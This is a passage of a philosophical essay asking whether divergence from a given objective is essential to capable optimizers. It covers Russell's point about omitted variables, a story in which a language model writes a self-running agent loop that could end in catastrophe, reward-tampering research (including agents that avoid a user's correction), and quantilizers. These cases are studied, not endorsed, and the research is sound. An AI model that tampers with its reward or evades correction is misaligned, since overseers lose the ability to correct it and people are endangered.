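Two people might agree that an optimizer always diverges from the objective it is given, but one might attribute this to the meaning of "optimizer" and the other to the meaning of "given". Fine describes a similar dispute about the claim that a person can remember only his own experiences, which some philosophers attribute to the meaning of "remember" and others to the meaning of "person".

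The condition about reasons that apply to everything does not require divergence to be unique to optimizers. Fine allows that it may be essential to the empty set that there are sets, although everything else is also such that there are sets. An essentialist can therefore accept that clerks diverge too, as long as optimizers diverge for a reason of their own.

An essentialist needs an explanation as well as a proof, because a proof can establish that something is true without showing why. If there were only finitely many possible capable optimizers, someone could examine them all, find that each one was misaligned, and still not know which feature of optimization was responsible.

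The three arguments below are reconstructions from the work of people who worry about powerful optimizers but were not arguing about essence in Fine's sense.

### Indifference to what the target omits

Stuart Russell described the problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on the website Edge. He wrote that a system optimizing a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result.

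Suppose a route planner also drives the car, and its only objective is to minimize travel time. Driving faster past a school saves time, so the planner drives as fast as the car allows. But dashboard brightness doesn't affect travel time, so the planner has no reason to change it.

An omitted variable can also affect the target without being pushed to an extreme. Suppose another planner minimises fuel, and the fuel used per kilometre at speed *v* is proportional to *v*/80 + 80/*v*. This sum is 2.5 at 40 kilometres per hour, 2 at 80 and 2.5 at 160, so the planner chooses 80, a moderate speed, although its objective mentions only fuel. Russell is therefore right to say that omitted variables are often, rather than always, set to extremes.

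The forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* replies that his remark is not obviously true. It is probably true if the system pushes the variables in its objective to values they would never normally reach. It may not be true if the variables only need to take plausible values, as when the driver asks to be home by six instead of as soon as possible. But the post's title counts reducing variance as dangerous too. For example, a planner that tried to make *certain* of arriving by six might find it useful to clear all other cars off the road.

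We can state the indifference exactly for the Boltzmann optimizer. For any two states *x* and *y*, the formula given earlier implies that

Ω*ₖ*(*g*, *p*)(*x*) / Ω*ₖ*(*g*, *p*)(*y*) = [*p*(*x*)/*p*(*y*)] × *e*^(*k*(*g*(*x*) − *g*(*y*))).

If the target *g* gives the two states the same value, the last factor is 1, and their relative probability stays the same at every power, however much people prefer one to the other. If *x* scores 0.1 higher on *g*, the factor is about 2.7 at power 10 and about 22,000 at power 100. As power increases, even a tiny advantage on the target eventually outweighs any difference in what the target omits.

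Not every optimizer is indifferent in this strict sense. Cross and colleagues also count a map as an optimizer if it puts all the probability on a single best state as soon as it has any power. If several states tie for best, such a map could always choose the one people prefer. But no optimizer can keep protecting an omitted feature when that lowers the target, because the target's expected value must approach its maximum.

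*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story in which this indifference leads to disaster without any bad motive. A language model has no wants or memory, and can think coherently for only about ten seconds at a time. When its user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, it suggests buying them online. He asks for a better way, and it writes a short program that repeatedly asks the model for ideas and runs the code it suggests. If he ran the program, copies of the model might organise themselves into a self-improving system that killed everyone in pursuit of paperclips.

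The story places the danger in optimality and treats agents as only the means by which it causes harm. Being very good at general tasks puts dangerous options within reach, and the program in the story was simply a good answer to the question. The post credits Yudkowsky with the idea that merely searching over possible futures is "intrinsically tangled with misalignment". That is very close to the essentialist claim, but the post presents it as an intuition, not a proof.

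This argument does well on several of the conditions. It uses a definition of optimization that doesn't mention divergence, and the indifference grows with power. It also explains why an optimizer gives up whatever stands in the way of its target. Let *Mx* mean that *x*'s target omits something its designers want, and let *Sx* mean that *x*, given enough power, will sacrifice that thing if this is the only way to reach the highest values of its target. The argument then supports

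□ₒ ∀*x*((*Ox* ∧ *Mx*) → *Sx*).

But the essentialist must also show that □ₒ ∀*x*(*Ox* → *Mx*), meaning that having an incomplete target is part of what it is to be a capable optimizer. In the paperclip story, the target is incomplete because the user asks only for paperclips but also wants to stay alive.

The essentialist's best reply is that a target becomes incomplete as the system gains more ways to act. For example, a target that is complete for a planner that only recommends routes can be incomplete for one that also controls the traffic lights.

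But, as we saw with the noughts-and-crosses program, a wider reach makes a mismatch more likely only because people care about so many things. The omission therefore comes from the system's reach combined with the range of human wishes. If *h* again stands for the nature of human wishes, the most that follows is a necessity with both subscripts, □ₒ,ₕ.

Indifference may well be a proprium of optimization, or even part of its definition. But the divergence is at best a joint product of an incomplete target and optimization's strict pursuit of it. A less diligent planner with the same target might have slowed down at the school.

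### Control over the reward

A very capable system might exploit the gaps in its target, but it might also change the target or interfere with how people convey it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries to maximize a numerical reward, which comes from a physical process such as a program that receives sensor readings. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that improperly influence this process. It excludes agents that merely exploit a badly written reward function. In one of its examples, rats that could press a button to stimulate their own pleasure centres became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep.

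On one account, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. An essentialist could argue from this that an agent's capability leads it to abandon its task, because a sufficiently capable agent can reach the process that supplies its reward and can usually get more reward by controlling that process than by doing the task.

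Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid of rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, but the reward function starts with the wrong settings, so that it rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also change each setting itself by stepping on a particular square. Suppose that there are one diamond and two rocks, each worth plus or minus 1. Three agents that plan perfectly then end up as follows:

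| How the agent judges its plans | What it does | Reward it observes per step | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever reward will arrive | Makes both settings positive and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| By its present reward function, allowing for how later changes will affect its own actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| By its present reward function, ignoring how later changes will affect its own actions | Passes the user, who corrects it, and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

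The standard agent maximizes the sum of *R*(*Sₜ*; Θ*ₜ*), where *Sₜ* is the state of the world at time *t* and Θ*ₜ* is the settings of the reward function at that time. The other two agents maximize the sum of *R*(*Sₜ*; Θ*ₖ*), where *k* is the present. Tampering with future settings cannot directly raise this sum, because the sum uses the present settings, which are already fixed.

If an agent values only the current reward function and takes later changes to that function into account, it has a reason to prevent people from correcting it. The agent that ignores those changes has no such reason. Everitt and colleagues describe another design, in which the agent treats what users tell it as evidence about the reward function they intend. This agent cannot change what the users intend, and it gains by making the evidence more informative.

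These safeguards are supposed to work however capable the agent becomes, but they assume, among other things, that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. If other agents could read the reward function, for example, an agent might change its own to convince them that it would cooperate. Everitt and colleagues accept that in many contexts their assumptions may not fully hold.

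They also claim only that the standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper, and it has no such goal if every state already earns the maximum reward. They use diagrams of cause and effect, which can prove that such a goal is absent but never that it is present. So they have not shown that every capable agent will tamper, and their safer designs are evidence that some would not.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, offer the essentialist a deeper argument. They find that an idealised agent that learns about its goal from observations can never distinguish a message from what the message refers to. Suppose that people send a robot a reward whenever the kitchen is clean. The robot can suppose that the clean kitchen satisfied them, or that sending the reward did. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, so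 the robot has a reason to take control of the reward.

In terms of probability, two hypotheses that predict the same observations keep their relative probability:

*P*(*H*₁ | data) / *P*(*H*₂ | data) = *P*(*H*₁) / *P*(*H*₂).

If these are the only two hypotheses, and the robot starts out 20 per cent confident that the reward itself is the goal, it will still be 20 per cent confident after a million rewards of the same kind.

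This ambiguity comes from the relation between evidence and what it is evidence for. A child whose parents praise her for tidying up could have the same doubt about what pleases them. Capability matters because only a capable agent can act on the doubt by seizing the means of reward. An essentialist would also have to remove the argument's limits. Cohen and colleagues say it follows "given a few assumptions", and they discuss ways to avoid the problem, such as training an agent to imitate people, though they raise concerns about each. Two of them wrote in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would "likely" be incompatible with humanity's survival, which is a forecast rather than a claim about every possible agent.

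A common reply is that a trained system need not pursue reward. (Cohen discusses the question in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.) Everitt and colleagues call an agent a reinforcement learning agent only if it optimizes a reward signal, so under their definition every such agent pursues reward. But a system trained with rewards might not fit that definition. A robot could come to pursue clean kitchens because training strengthened whatever behaviour led to them, and such a robot would gain nothing by seizing the reward.

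The essentialist can try to turn this reply into a dilemma, but the dilemma isn't specific to optimizers. If the robot pursues the reward signal, it diverges from what people intended, and if it pursues clean kitchens, it diverges from the signal they gave it. Any system whose given objective differs from the intended one will diverge from at least one of them, since nothing can match two different objectives at once. The mismatch existed before the robot pursued anything, because people used a signal to stand for a clean kitchen.

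Reward tampering is therefore another joint product. It requires an agent that pursues a signal, a signal that can differ from what people want, and enough capability for the agent to gain access to the means of reward. A program with its objective written into its code, such as the one that plays noughts and crosses, may have no reward signal to tamper with.

### Objectives that one party gives another

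Both arguments rely on a gap between what people want and what reaches the system. An essentialist might therefore argue directly from that gap. A system that serves somebody must get its objective from that person, who can convey what they want only through words, rewards or examples, which the system must then interpret.

There is good evidence that this is difficult. Cross and colleagues cite a proof that nobody can deduce the preferences of irrational agents from their behaviour alone. They also cite work on contracts, which finds that it is often practically impossible to identify every circumstance that might arise. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) examine the hypothesis that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of some reward signal, and set out to specify exactly what a goal must be like for this to be true. If a person's goal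 did not meet those requirements, no choice of reward would convey it faithfully.

A counting argument strengthens the point. Suppose the designers can send a three-bit message, and the system adopts one objective in response to each message. There are eight possible messages, so the system can adopt at most eight objectives. If the designers might want any of ten different objectives, no message will make the system adopt at least two of them. The same problem arises with a message of *N* bits whenever the designers might want more than 2*ᴺ* different objectives.

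This is a real necessity, and better engineering cannot remove it without a longer message. But it guarantees failure only for some wishes. Designers who have one of the other eight wishes can convey it perfectly and get exactly what they want. Requirements on goals work the same way, since a goal that meets them can be conveyed as a reward.

The argument also has little to do with optimization. If the system were a filing cabinet that opened a different drawer for each message, the same two wishes would still be lost. And some optimizers, such as Flint's tree or a person who decides to learn the piano, don't receive an objective from anyone else.

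An essentialist could answer that AI systems are artefacts, and that a purpose given by a maker is part of what an artefact is. Even if this is right, it shows only that *having* a given objective is part of their nature, not that diverging from it is. Chairs may by nature be things people make to sit on, but many chairs hold the people who sit on them, so failing at that purpose is not part of their nature. As in Fine's example about memory, the word to examine is "given". Divergence that arises when an objective is given is a joint product of the giver's wishes, the message and the recipient's interpretation, so it is neither essential to optimization nor a proprium of it.

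### Quantilizers as a test case

If strong optimization turns a faulty target into harm, one solution is to optimize less. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way of doing this that she called quantilization. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer doesn't look for the single best action. It follows these steps:

- Start with a base distribution, γ, which might give each action the probability that a person would take it.
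- Rank the actions by their expected value on the target.
- Keep the top fraction *q* of the distribution, such as the top 1 per cent, and choose an action from it at random, in proportion to the original probabilities.

With *q* equal to 1, the quantilizer simply imitates γ. As *q* approaches 0, it chooses the highest-ranked action that γ allows.

The safety guarantee is easy to prove. Let *Q*(*a*) be the probability that the quantilizer takes an action *a*, and γ(*a*) the probability under the base distribution. Choosing from the top fraction *q* can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/*q*, so *Q*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*. If every action has a cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative, adding up the costs gives

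Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The expected cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution when *q* is 0.1, and at most 100 times when *q* is 0.01. This limit holds even if the designers don't know which actions are costly. If people would do something disastrous once in a million choices, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 would do it at most once in 10,000. A maximizer would do it every time if the disastrous action scored highest on its target.

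The railway junction example illustrates this. The faulty proxy is the same as before. Under the base distribution, the setting that causes a crash has a probability of 1 per cent, and the other three settings have 33 per cent each.

| Fraction *q* | Target is the proxy: chance of a crash | Target is the proxy: expected human value | Target is human values: expected human value |
|---|---|---|---|
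| 1 | 1% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0 | 0.90 |

A mild quantilizer does better than imitation even with the faulty proxy. But the guarantee is limited by the quality of the base distribution, and here a crash is certain at *q* = 0.01 even though the bound still holds.

MIRI also says that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. With *q* at 0.1, a quantilizer can make a disastrous action up to 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so over three separate choices a disastrous sequence can become up to 1,000 times as likely. MIRI adds that a quantilizer might build a maximizer to do its work, although it will rarely do so if this is very unlikely under the base distribution.

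Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the value of a quantilizer also depends on the kind of error in the proxy. He assumes the base distribution comes from reasonably good human demonstrations. If the proxy can seriously overestimate how well an action serves the designer but can underestimate it only to a limited extent, quantilization offers the best guarantee. If only the underestimates can be serious, either pure imitation or full optimization offers the best guarantee. If neither kind of error is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

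Carey also compared the methods on three computer games with faulty rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, while its true score depended on moving forward and not falling over. An agent trained to maximize the faulty reward learned to lean forward and fall. In all three games, quantilizers achieved better true scores than agents that maximized the faulty reward. They clearly beat imitation in the hopping game but did somewhat worse than it in the other two. The guarantee applied only in pinball, one of those two, so the theory did not predict where quantilizers would do best.

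By the definitions compared earlier, a quantilizer with a fixed *q* is an optimizer of limited power. On Yudkowsky's measure, with γ as the default distribution, choosing from the top 1 per cent takes at least log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of optimization. If there are finitely many states, a quantilizer with *q* = 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is optimizing power, also meets all four conditions of the definition by Cross and colleagues. An essentialist might say that a quantilizer is safer because it is no longer an optimizer, but these definitions don't support that.

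The essentialist could still deny that the quantilizer is *capable*. If "capable" means reaching high values of the target, capability is a matter of degree. At the junction, the quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 has an expected proxy value of 0.91, compared with 0.67 for the base distribution and a maximum of 1. To exclude it, she would have to say that only maximizers are capable. Her claim would then apply only to maximizers, and a maximizer whose target was human values would still send both trains straight on.

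Quantilizers reduce the harm that divergence does, but they don't show how to separate divergence from optimization. The quantilizer at the junction has the same faulty target as the maximizer and still ranks a crash above every other result. The last column of the table does separate the two, because there the same optimizer has the right target.

We can also describe a quantilizer as a perfect optimizer with restricted options. It uses the way of choosing an action that maximizes the expected value of its target, subject to the rule that no action may become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under γ. It behaves the same whether we call it a weak optimizer or a restricted one, so we cannot tell from the description alone whether optimization was the source of the problem.

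### Where to intervene

The source of divergence affects what engineers can hope to achieve. If optimization itself were the source, improving the target would never be enough, and engineers could only limit the harm or refrain from building capable optimizers. Quantilizers would be a reasonable way to limit the harm, though they would be somewhat less capable. But a proponent of another approach remarked in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

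If the target is at fault, engineers can change the target and leave the optimizer alone. One approach is to make AI systems averse to risk by giving them a target with diminishing returns, so that each additional unit of what they pursue is worth less than the one before. For example, if the value of an amount is its square root, a certain 50 units is worth about 7.1, while an even chance of 100 units or nothing is worth only 5. Such a system still maximizes expected value, but it has less reason to gamble on a dangerous plan. This does not correct a wrong target, so it mainly limits harm.

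If misalignment comes from the way people specify the target, a better way of conveying it may help more than a longer list of instructions. Engineers might prevent the agent from tampering with its reward, let people correct the objective after the system starts work, or build the system to treat instructions as evidence about what people want. Everitt and colleagues' designs take this approach, but they address only whether the reward process matches the intended task, not the possibility that training produces a system with some other objective.

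When several natures produce the divergence together, engineers have more ways to prevent it. Iron rusts because of what iron, water and oxygen are, and people prevent rust by painting the iron, keeping it dry or using a different alloy. Similarly, engineers at the railway junction could correct the proxy, weaken the optimizer or fit a lock that makes the crash impossible. Even if they fully understood the source of the divergence, they would not know from that alone which remedy was cheapest or most reliable. A lock is the obvious choice at a junction with two switches, but an equivalent is much harder to find for a system that can act almost anywhere.
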